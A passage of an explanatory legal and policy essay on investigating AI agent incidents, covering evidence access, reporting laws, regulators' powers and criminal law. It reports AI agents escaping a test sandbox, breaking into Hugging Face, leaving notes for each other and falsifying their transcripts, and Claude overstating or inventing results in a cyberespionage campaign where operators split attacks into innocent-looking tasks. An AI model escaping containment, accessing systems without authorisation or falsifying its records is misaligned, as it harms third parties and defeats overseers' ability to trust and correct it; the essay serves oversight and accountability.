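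Companies have serious reasons to resist even this much access. Transcripts and training data can reveal methods that competitors would like to copy. Weights are a greater risk, since anyone who steals them can run the model without safeguards. The transcript of a successful break-in may contain working instructions that others could reuse. Logs and training data can also include personal information about people unconnected to the incident.

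Outside investigators can also be targets. METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later systematically probed METR's public systems. METR believes that nobody reached sensitive information, but a body holding evidence from several AI companies would be an attractive target.

Companies evidently differ on how much of an agent's reasoning has to stay private. OpenAI limited how much of its agents' raw reasoning the outside team could publish, whereas Anthropic released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others could build on its analysis. OpenAI may have had more to protect, however, if its research model was more sensitive.

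One option is to keep the evidence at the company and have investigators examine it there, in a secure room, on machines with no outside connection. They would take out only notes that someone has checked for confidential information. If the company alone does the checking, it can remove embarrassing facts along with confidential ones, so an independent referee should settle disputes over what is removed.

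A restricted interface would reduce the exposure further. Investigators would ask the company's machines to run a replay or a search and would receive the results, without copying the model or reading all the data. A search of training transcripts could return only counts and a few examples with the names removed. But the company would run the interface and could see every request. Investigators could test its searches with planted cases, and use attestation to confirm that the company had loaded the right model.

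A person will still need to read some evidence in full. A public body could give this work to cleared staff, who have passed background checks, face penalties for leaking and may not move straight to a competitor. Clearance helps protect trade secrets and security, but it does less to protect personal data, because people whose messages are in the logs may reasonably object to any stranger reading them.

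Apollo Research goes further in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026), which calls for outside evaluators with the same access as employees. Apollo is mainly concerned with testing, and argues that examining a model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who already had access could also begin an inquiry without weeks of negotiation. Apollo has an interest in the proposal because it has been taking steps to become an embedded evaluator. Some companies seem to be moving in this direction. Jurkovic and colleagues expect future reviews at Anthropic to have different terms because the company has since announced broader access for independent evaluators.

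Access could also depend on how serious the incident is. For a small loss with an obvious cause, the transcript and the model version would usually be enough. Damage to another organisation's systems would justify replays and interviews. Ablations and searches of training data would be only for cases with grave harm, or with signs that the agent knew it was overstepping and that other models might do the same.

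Investigators have to choose a level of access before they know what happened. Anthropic's first diagnosis, in July, would have justified only a light inquiry into how a contractor had set up a test. Any graded system should therefore judge severity partly by what the agent could have done, require the company to preserve everything from the start, and let investigators request more access if the first explanation proves inadequate.

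## What must companies report, and what can regulators compel?

An authority cannot ask for transcripts or replays until it knows that an incident has happened. In 2026, authorities learned of incidents mainly from the companies' own announcements. On July 21, OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The attack had ended eight days earlier. Outsiders sometimes discover incidents too. According to *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office, researchers found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June.

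A reporting law should make the discovery of incidents depend less on luck and goodwill. California's was in force all summer, but a state official concluded that it did not cover the Hugging Face attack.

### The main reporting laws

The EU's AI Act has two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, for which companies must also keep logs. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models on the European market, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A Code of Practice sets out the details, and companies can sign it to help show that they comply. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed.

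In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable ones. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law that addresses incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Congress has not passed an equivalent law.

| | EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk (Article 55) | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
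|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | A serious incident. The Code also lists serious cybersecurity breaches | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with model weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer | Similar to California's, after amendments in 2026 |
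| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Without undue delay. Under the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on severity | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Recipient | Market surveillance authority in the country of the incident | The Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
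| Content | A first report may be incomplete, with a full one to follow | Relevant information and possible remedies. Under the Code, also the chain of events and a root cause analysis | Date, short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use | Similar to California's |
| Penalty | Set by national law | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
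| Applies from | In practice, December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

The dates for Article 73 follow from the delay to the high-risk rules that Gardhouse and colleagues describe. Until those rules take effect, the Article 73 duty covers hardly any systems. So only two of the four sets of rules, California's and the one for general-purpose models, had any force when OpenAI's agents escaped.

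CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts New York's 72-hour reporting deadline with the tiered deadlines in California and the Code of Practice. When a deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. California's 15 days run from when the developer discovers the incident. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, so a 15-day deadline would have expired on August 4 and a 72-hour one on July 23. Neither would have required OpenAI to report after the June 27 alert, because OpenAI did not yet understand what the alert meant.

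### Would an incident during testing count?

Most of the laws in the table don't cover an incident in which an agent under test escapes onto the internet, breaks into another company's servers, copies some data and falsifies part of its own transcript, but nobody is hurt. This is roughly what happened in July.

In California, the injury triggers do not apply, and the catastrophic risk trigger covers only risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One example in the law's definition, a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight, describes this kind of event fairly well, but the event is too small to meet the threshold.

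The deception trigger comes closer to applying. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The behaviour must occur outside a test designed to bring it out, and it must show a materially greater catastrophic risk. ExploitGym was designed to bring out hacking, not tampering with transcripts, so at least part of the July behaviour arguably meets the condition about tests. The requirement of greater catastrophic risk is harder to apply. One could argue that hundreds of agents coordinating an attack and faking records shows more risk than anyone had assumed, or that small, clumsy forgeries aimed at an imaginary grader show very little.

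The state took the narrower view. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. KQED's headline, *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, reflects the same reading. But the outside researchers discovered the falsified transcripts during a visit that began on August 15, after Snow spoke, so he probably did not know about the evidence most relevant to the deception trigger. Any threshold that depends on what the agent was doing creates this difficulty, because the company has to investigate before it can tell whether it must report.

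New York's law would have given the same answer, more quickly, if it had been in force.

In Europe, Article 73 would not have applied even without the delay. The AI Act excludes research and testing on systems and models before they reach the market, and an internal test of hacking skills is not one of the high-risk uses. But if a bank's deployed credit-scoring agent unlawfully discriminates against applicants in 2028, the provider will probably have to report the discrimination.

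Article 55 of the EU AI Act is the provision most likely to have required OpenAI to report the attack. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI could argue was outside the Act. But the Code of Practice covers serious incidents throughout a model's life and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A small share of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI had already put that model on the European market, it would be hard to argue that the Act didn't cover its part in the attack. A cautious company would have reported the attack, though there was a respectable legal argument for not doing so.

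The harm might also be too small. Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets but no other customer-facing material, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That is a serious breach for a hosting company, but it is not clearly "serious harm to property".

Unauthorised access by an agent to someone else's systems would be a better trigger for reporting than any of these, regardless of the damage. A company can usually establish within days whether such access occurred, without first deciding what the agent intended. This trigger would also have covered all four of Anthropic's incidents. It would produce more reports, some of them trivial, and *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, treats how to sort incident reports as one of the main choices facing the state. But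 the numbers so far look manageable. California alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and a small office could read that many short reports.

OpenAI, the company that prompted calls for a wider reporting duty, now supports one. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In November the state published its own recommendations, which would expand incident reporting, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and give the state the power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the summary in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). The summary does not define which incidents companies would have to report under the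 expanded rules.

### What a report is good for

A California report does not have to include a transcript or the exact version of the model. It alerts the state that there is something to ask about. The Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) also takes reports from the public, through a portal described in its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A victim such as Hugging Face could use the portal, but Hugging Face would not have known which developer to name.

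CalMatters (2025) notes that the public cannot use records requests to obtain the incident reports the state receives. The legislature and the governor can receive the contents, possibly with redactions. Confidentiality probably makes companies more candid, but it also means that a victim or attorney general in another state may never learn that a report exists.

SB 53 does require one document that covers models before release. Large developers must regularly send the state their assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, as O'Melveny explains. An investigator could compare that assessment with what later went wrong. But the assessment is a forecast, and a developer might write a reasonable one without mentioning that agents were leaving each other notes on a package server.

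California may also stop being the first to receive incident reports. The California Legislature's text lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict, even if it does not require reports to go to the state. Companies would then avoid filing twice, but the state would have to arrange to get copies.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate a serious incident, and must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. For an agent, replacing the model or rewriting the system prompt could count as such a change. The provider can still switch the agent off. The requirement to inform the authorities before making such changes would be worth adding to the American laws.

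### Powers in the European Union

The AI Act divides investigative powers between EU and national regulators. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products are safe and lawful, supervise most AI systems built on those models.

| Power | AI Office, over general-purpose models | National authorities, over AI systems |
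|---|---|---|
| Documents | Can request documentation and any information needed to check compliance | Can request documents; for high-risk systems, also full access to training and testing data |
| Testing the model or system | Can evaluate the model if documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk | Can test systems, with wider access for high-risk ones |
| Source code | Can request it for an evaluation | High-risk systems only, when necessary and after other checks prove insufficient |
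| Inspections | No express power to enter premises | Can inspect premises, including without notice |
| If the company refuses | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Penalties under national law |

The power to evaluate models is the most useful of these for an agent incident. The AI Office can demand access through an API or other technical means and can appoint independent experts. If it can get the exact version involved, it can run the kind of replays that Anthropic ran on its own models. The model's source code would often explain less, although demanding it sounds more intrusive, because most of a model's behaviour comes from its weights and not from the program that runs them. The code for the agent's scaffold and for the sandbox it escaped from could explain more.

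The AI Office's lack of an inspection power over models is a weakness. It cannot go to a developer's office and copy a server, so it has to request records and rely on the threat of a fine if a company withholds them or supplies incomplete or misleading information. A fine is of limited help to an investigator who does not know what is missing.

Some cases will involve both levels of authority. Suppose a French company sells a recruitment agent that runs on an American developer's model, and the agent starts rejecting applicants for no lawful reason. Once the high-risk rules apply, the French authority can demand the company's documents and data. But the fault may lie in the model, and the company has only a customer's access to that. Under Article 75 of the Act, the authority can ask the AI Office to obtain the missing information, which the Office must supply within 30 days. Many developers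 also keep API records for 30 days, so the logs might be deleted before the Office replies unless the authority secures them first.

If one company provides both the model and the agent, the AI Office supervises the agent as well and has the powers of a market surveillance authority. This should simplify investigations of products such as ChatGPT. Gardhouse and colleagues doubt the division in general, arguing that agents make it less clear which authority is responsible and may delay intervention. They seem right about agents built from many companies' components.

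The AI Office gained the power to fine model providers on August 2, 2026, nearly three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended. It can now ask about earlier events, but a fine for conduct before that date would invite a legal challenge. Its powers are four months old, and nobody outside the Commission can yet judge how well they work on an uncooperative developer.

### What American authorities asked of OpenAI

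The United States has no counterpart to the AI Office's powers, so state attorneys general and senators used the tools they already had.

| Demand (2026) | What it sought | Legal basis | If OpenAI refuses | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from 15 attorneys general, August | Preservation of all materials about the intrusion | The duty to keep evidence for expected litigation | No direct penalty, but a court can later punish the loss of evidence | The letter secured records and did not request copies |
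| Alabama's subpoena, August | Evidence about oversight and safeguards | State consumer protection law | The state can seek a court order, and defying one is contempt | OpenAI promised authorities a technical report |
| Letters from Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, September | Answers, internal communications and technical information | Congressional oversight | No penalty without a subpoena | OpenAI's chief executive declined to attend a hearing, and the company pointed to its published report |
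| California's subpoena, September 30 | Information about incidents involving OpenAI's models | The attorney general's investigative powers | The state can seek a court order, and defying one is contempt | By the state's account, a few dozen redacted communications and public material |
| California's lawsuit, November 16 | Changes in practice, civil penalties and surrender of profits | Unfair competition and public nuisance law | The court can compel evidence and impose sanctions | Pending |

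The preservation demand was the quickest of the early steps and probably the most useful. It covered everything "relating in any way" to the intrusion, including other accounts and services that the agents used, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Forkast adds that it also covered pre-release models, safety policies and testing procedures, and that the attorneys general warned of sanctions if OpenAI lost evidence. They also asked for any notes the agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping its controls, according to Stan's *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), so they had evidently thought about how agents work.

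The letter reached OpenAI about three weeks after the attack. OpenAI appears to have kept its records for much longer than that, but another company may not. A preservation demand takes so little effort that an authority could send one on the day it hears of an incident.

Alabama followed with a subpoena. Its attorney general, Steve Marshall, said he would examine OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards" during the test, according to Kanchwala in *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. OpenAI responded that it would send a technical report to the relevant authorities and publish its findings once its review was complete. It published the report a few days later. A published report is useful to a state, but a subpoena is meant to obtain information that the company would not have chosen to publish.

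The senators' questions were more specific but easier to ignore. Blumenthal asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and every website they had used to coordinate. He also asked whether the company had withheld data from the outside researchers, and when it had told its Safety and Security Committee about the breaches. He wanted answers by September 24. Hawley, who chairs the subcommittee investigating the attack, set a deadline of October 1. He asked for detailed internal communications and the reasoning behind OpenAI leaders' decisions (Kapko, 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*).

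A senator's letter cannot compel a company to provide evidence, but a congressional subpoena can. A committee or subcommittee must be willing to issue the subpoena, and anyone who defies it risks prosecution for contempt. Unlike a regulator's investigation, a congressional one can depend on which party controls the chamber. Hawley is a Republican and will lose his chair when Democrats take over the Senate in January 2027, possibly before his investigation is finished. Democrats also won the House, where they had been preparing a select committee on AI with subpoena power, according to LaCasse (2026) in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Members of the committees that already oversee AI may resist the new committee.

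### California's subpoena and lawsuit

California went furthest. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on September 30, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued less than seven weeks later.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications that described selected incidents at a high level. It accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Blumenthal had requested much the same information.

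According to Xinhua, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, about a third. How alarming the figure is depends on what OpenAI counted as an incident, since an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and one that broke into a hospital could each count as one.

In its lawsuit, the state also alleges attacks well beyond Hugging Face, including unauthorised access to foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. It said it had shared information constructively with the attorney general and made extensive efforts to be transparent (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

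It is not even clear how OpenAI learned of its role in the attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. In OpenAI's own chronology, an internal alert led it to link its agents to the attack, and it then told Hugging Face that they were probably responsible. The two accounts may be compatible, since Hugging Face had announced a security incident four days earlier. The internal alert of July 19 and the messages between the companies would settle the question, and a subpoena ought to produce such records within weeks.

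The lawsuit gives California a second way to get them. In discovery, the stage of a civil case in which each side must disclose evidence, the state can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. A judge can overrule OpenAI's objections and penalise it for withholding evidence. Discovery is slow, though, and a protective order for trade secrets may keep much of the evidence from the public. People outside the case could wait years to learn why the agents behaved as they did.

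### Why consumer protection law, and where it fits badly

Consumer protection statutes are convenient for state attorneys general. Every state has one, they use broad terms such as "unfair" and "deceptive", and they usually let the attorney general issue subpoenas before filing a case. The state generally does not have to prove a crime or show that an individual had a guilty mind, which helps greatly when the immediate actor is software. Attorneys general have also recently used these laws against AI companies. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive in June (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026), and by November at least eight states were suing over alleged harm from ChatGPT, according to Boone.

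Those cases are about a product and its users. The Hugging Face attack came from a test, and it harmed another company that had not bought the agents or even heard of them. A lawyer for the state therefore has to identify a consumer, and could do so by arguing that OpenAI's customers relied on its promises about safety. That argument is central to California's claim that the company misled the public. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model, but by OpenAI's account the model was unreleased and escaped from a test. The difference matters because a consumer statute is much easier to apply to something a company has put on the market.

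To show deception, the state must compare what OpenAI said about its safeguards with what its staff knew. Emails and the June 27 alert are good evidence for that. Whether training had rewarded the agents for cheating matters less to the claim, although it matters most for preventing another attack. Establishing the root cause is neither necessary nor sufficient for the state to win its case.

California's public nuisance claim fits the facts better because it treats unsafe testing as a danger to the community, whatever the company promised its customers. Lawyers have more often used public nuisance against things like pollution, and a court will have to decide how far it extends to a risk that has mostly not led to harm.

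The size of the penalties is also hard to predict. Xinhua reports that California is seeking $2,500 for each proven violation by each of two defendants. If the court counted each of the 80 admitted incidents once against both, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of people who received a misleading statement, which could make the total enormous. The claim for profits could also be worth far more than $400,000. A company deciding whether to hand over damaging transcripts therefore cannot easily estimate what withholding them would cost, and neither can the state.

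Litigation gives OpenAI a strong reason to say as little as possible. CrowdStrike checked OpenAI's findings while assisting the company's outside lawyers, so OpenAI may be able to argue that some of this work is privileged, meaning the state cannot demand it. An engineer who would have explained a mistake freely to a safety investigator may now speak only through a lawyer.

### A data protection regulator's powers in Britain

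The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has powers that would suit an agent investigation if personal data is involved. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, it can order a company to supply information. It can also serve an assessment notice, which lets its staff enter premises, examine equipment and documents, and watch the company process data. In an agent case, staff might use this to see how the company retrieves a transcript instead of relying on an extract it prepares. After such a notice, it is a crime to destroy or falsify records to keep them from the regulator. A company that disobeys the notice risks a fine of up to £17.5 million or 4 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added powers to require people to attend interviews and to make a company pay for an expert report.

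The ICO also has a low threshold for reporting. An organisation must normally notify it of a personal data breach within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The duty falls on whoever was responsible for the data, which in a case like July's would be the victim, not the agent's developer. The ICO would therefore learn of the break-in quickly, but from a company that could not identify what had broken in.

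Data protection law covers an email assistant that leaks its user's correspondence, and it would cover an agent that copied a British customer database. It does not apply if an agent sabotages a factory or steals source code that contains no personal information. Foreign developers can also contest whether the law applies to them. The ICO fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, more than £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal overturned the fine the following year because it found that the ICO lacked jurisdiction. In October 2025, after more than three years of dispute mostly about jurisdiction, a higher tribunal largely sided with the ICO.

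### From a legal power to an answer

A company can comply with a demand and still leave investigators poorly informed. If an authority subpoenas "all relevant transcripts", the company decides which ones are relevant. The authority would do better to also demand a second record of the same events, such as network logs. It could then repeat the sampling check that exposed the gaps in OpenAI's early selections.

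The wording of a demand also matters. An attorney general's office that asks for "communications about the incident" may receive only press statements. It is more likely to get useful evidence if it asks for the agent's raw reasoning, the exact model version and settings, the tool results and the alerts that staff closed. To do that, it has to know what records an agent leaves behind.

Even if California won every argument and OpenAI handed over every transcript, the state would still need computing power to analyse them and people able to check the results. The outside researchers had free use of OpenAI's models for their analysis. Without its own resources, the state would have to ask OpenAI, the defendant, to help analyse the evidence.

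The ICO's investigation of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy accused of misusing Facebook users' data, shows that a regulator can obtain a large amount of evidence and still take years to reach its conclusions. The ICO demanded access to the company's records in March 2018, then spent more than two weeks getting a warrant to search its offices. In October 2020, more than two years after Cambridge Analytica closed, Elizabeth Denham, then the Information Commissioner, sent Parliament a letter with the ICO's final conclusions. She wrote that the investigation had gathered 700 terabytes of data, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents.

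## What changes when police and prosecutors investigate?

Police can arrest people and, with a warrant, search homes and seize computers. But prosecutors need more proof than regulators do. They must identify a defendant and prove every part of an offence beyond reasonable doubt, usually including what the defendant knew or intended. The defendant can stay silent, see the prosecution's evidence and challenge it.

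Suppose the evidence makes it 70 percent likely that a particular contractor poisoned the financial assistant's training data. A regulator could order better checks on the data. A civil court could find against the contractor, because it only has to decide which account is more likely, but a criminal jury should acquit.

If prosecutors rely on replays, the defence will ask for the same model, scaffold and settings to test how often the agent does the same thing without the alleged instruction. American prosecutors must disclose favourable evidence that they hold, but the model usually belongs to a company that is not a party to the case. The defence may need its own court order to get access, and the company may object that the model is a trade secret.

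### Tying an account to a person

When a person uses an agent to commit a crime, the law is fairly simple and the hard part is finding the person. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented example. The operators split their attacks into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, and told Claude they worked for real security firms. The sustained activity eventually led Anthropic to detect the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, notified victims and coordinated with authorities. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions among roughly 30 targets.

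Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous capabilities, described the case under oath in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He said Anthropic had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity and had shared technical indicators with its partners. Such indicators typically include internet addresses and file fingerprints, and they help others recognise the same intruder. In its report, Anthropic does not name the authorities or describe the evidence they received.

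Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, but people made the main decisions, approving the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials, and the choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. A prosecutor would care most about that approval, because it shows that someone knew what the agent had found and chose to continue. The connection used to send the approval may also help to identify that person. The operator's false claim to work for a security firm is useful evidence too, since someone who tells that lie probably knows that the access is unauthorised.

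Claude also wrote files recording the services it had discovered, the credentials it had taken and the progress of each attack, so that operators could hand over work to each other. These files are not reliable evidence on their own, because Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. A prosecutor who relied on the transcript alone might charge someone with a break-in that never happened, so investigators have to confirm each break-in from the victims' logs.

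The victims' logs are not enough by themselves, because planning the attack and writing its code would have left records only with Anthropic and the attackers. The targets could have seen some of the early activity, since scanning a company's network sends traffic to that network. Lee therefore goes a little too far in arguing, in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, that the opening stages took place inside Anthropic's systems, where the targets could not see them. Graham told lawmakers that companies need "good and quick and sensitive channels" for sharing what they find, according to Axios.

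No public charges appear to have followed the campaign. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state, but prosecutors need individuals to charge. They sometimes charge people they are unlikely to arrest. In 2025, for example, the Justice Department announced charges against 12 Chinese nationals, including contract hackers and law enforcement officers, over other intrusions.

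### When nobody ordered the break-in

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the published accounts of the July attack would read like an indictment with a confession if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports his remark alongside several less confident opinions. But replacing the agent with an employee also adds a human state of mind, the element of the offense that is missing from the actual case.

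Four of the Act's offences are relevant:

| Offence | What the defendant must do | Required state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information, section 1030(a)(2) | Access a computer without authorisation and obtain information | Intentional access |
| Damage by sending code, (a)(5)(A) | Send a program or command that causes damage | Knowing transmission and intentional damage |
| Reckless damage, (a)(5)(B) | Access a computer without authorisation and cause damage | Intentional access and reckless damage |
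| Damage and loss, (a)(5)(C) | Access a computer without authorisation and cause damage and loss | Intentional access only |

Lawyers who think a developer could be liable tend to point to the offence of reckless damage. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) argue in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company might recklessly disregard a known risk if it runs a capable hacking model with its safeguards off and some connection to the outside world. They cite the case of Robert Morris, whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991.

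One problem with this theory is that the access must be intentional, even if recklessness is enough for the damage. Morris meant his program to enter other people's computers, even if he did not mean to crash them, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to stay in a sandbox. Proving damage may also be difficult, because the Act defines it as impairing data or a system. Copying files may not qualify, although the malicious change that one agent submitted to a Hugging Face repository might.

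Prosecutors could try to prove knowledge by showing that a defendant was wilfully blind, meaning they deliberately avoided confirming a fact. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) applies this to a user who gives a vague instruction. Suppose a shopkeeper tells an agent to find out what a competitor charges its trade customers, and the agent guesses a password. A court might ask whether the shopkeeper knew the agent was capable of hacking and deliberately avoided learning how it got its answers. The law firm thinks intent is much harder to prove when neither the developer nor the operator could have anticipated what the agent did, unless they ignored warnings or disabled safety controls.

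OpenAI had switched off safeguards, and its staff had seen the June 27 alert and the takeover of the package server. A prosecutor would certainly ask about this. But staff who misunderstand an alert are careless at worst. To show wilful blindness, the prosecutor would need evidence that someone suspected the truth and chose not to check.

Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not look to a CFAA charge under the current statute. Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks developers are losing this defence, because only the first company whose agents broke out could say it did not know they might. That is a good argument about foreseeability, but knowing that agents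 sometimes escape differs from intending one to enter somebody's computer, so Bailey's reading of the law seems better for what happened in July.

A ruling in a civil case has since made the meaning of "access" less certain. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for users. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), the federal appeals court that covers California found on August 4 that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers. The Act punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person, and the court treated the assistant as a tool. It found that the user had accessed Amazon, through a browser on the user's own machine. Perplexity's servers received screenshots and sent back instructions, but never contacted Amazon directly.

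The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which ambiguity in a criminal statute favours the defendant. It worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

Ropes & Gray's *In Law360, Attorneys Examine What Amazon v. Perplexity Decision Means* (2026) suggests that liability may depend on whether the user's device or the AI itself communicates with the other server. That could hurt OpenAI, because in July it had no outside user to whom a court could attribute the access. But prosecutors would still have to prove intent, and Judge Smith limited the ruling to the facts of the case, leaving open whether a company might control an agent in a way that means the company itself gains entry.

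Political pressure favours prosecution. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage a computer illegally. Such an order can shift investigators and money to these cases, but prosecutors must still prove everything the Act requires.

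A developer is also not normally an accomplice when a customer misuses its agent. Just Security explains that aiding and abetting typically requires the purpose of seeing the crime succeed, not just knowledge of it. Anthropic, whose model the spies had deceived, did not come close to meeting that standard.

Legislators could create a different offence. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* raises the possibility that a 1990 hacking statute leaves a gap, and asks when it should be a crime to release a dangerous system recklessly or negligently. Such an offence would fit the July incident better than existing hacking law does, because a court would examine what the developer knew when it started the test. It would also give the developer's staff more reason to stay silent after an incident.

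### Getting records from an AI company

Whoever the suspect is, police usually need the AI company's records, and they need different legal instruments for different kinds. In the United States the main ones are:

| Instrument | What it gets | Who issues it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation request | Nothing yet; the company keeps existing records for 90 days, renewable once | Police or prosecutors, without a judge | Cannot save what the company never stored |
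| Subpoena | Account details, such as a name and payment information | Often a grand jury, through prosecutors | Does not reach a customer's prompts or the model's responses |
| Search warrant | Prompts, responses and files | A judge, on probable cause | Must specify what police are looking for |

OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests follows this scheme and requires a warrant for users' content. The company normally notifies users before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids it, and may also tell them about a preservation request. Police who want to avoid alerting a suspect should therefore get a secrecy order early. OpenAI can disclose data without legal process only in an emergency, to prevent death or serious physical injury, and this would exclude most break-ins.

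The warrant requirement comes from the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that prompts and responses count as the contents of electronic communications. For more than 20 years, courts have accepted that traffic between a person's browser and a website is an electronic communication, even though no human is at the other end. The same reasoning would probably cover the instructions that a customer's agent exchanges with a model. It would not cover transcripts of OpenAI's own tests, because the company was not holding them for a customer. A grand jury subpoena should normally be enough to obtain those transcripts.

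The warrants known so far concern chatbots. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, discusses the first known federal warrant for OpenAI's user data. An undercover investigator had been talking online to the unidentified administrator of several child abuse websites, who described some of his ChatGPT prompts and the answers. The government asked OpenAI for information about the person who had entered those prompts. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet, and the government has since arrested a suspect.

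In a stalking case, the FBI already knew the suspect's name and wanted the suspect's conversations with Grok. Court Watch's *FBI Got Grok to Hand Over Prompts Used to Create Nonconsensual Porn* reports that the FBI used a warrant in January to obtain the prompts behind about 200 sexual videos of a woman who closely resembled the victim's wife.

OpenAI received only 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, though that was twice as many as in the previous six months. Damien Diggs, a former federal prosecutor, expects many more warrants like the one to OpenAI, according to Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025).

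The ChatGPT case is the more useful model when a hacking victim cannot identify the account. Police could take a distinctive command from the victim's logs and ask the AI company which account's agent produced it. OpenAI's policy requires that a request identify the account unambiguously, but in the ChatGPT case two unusual prompts and their answers were evidently enough.

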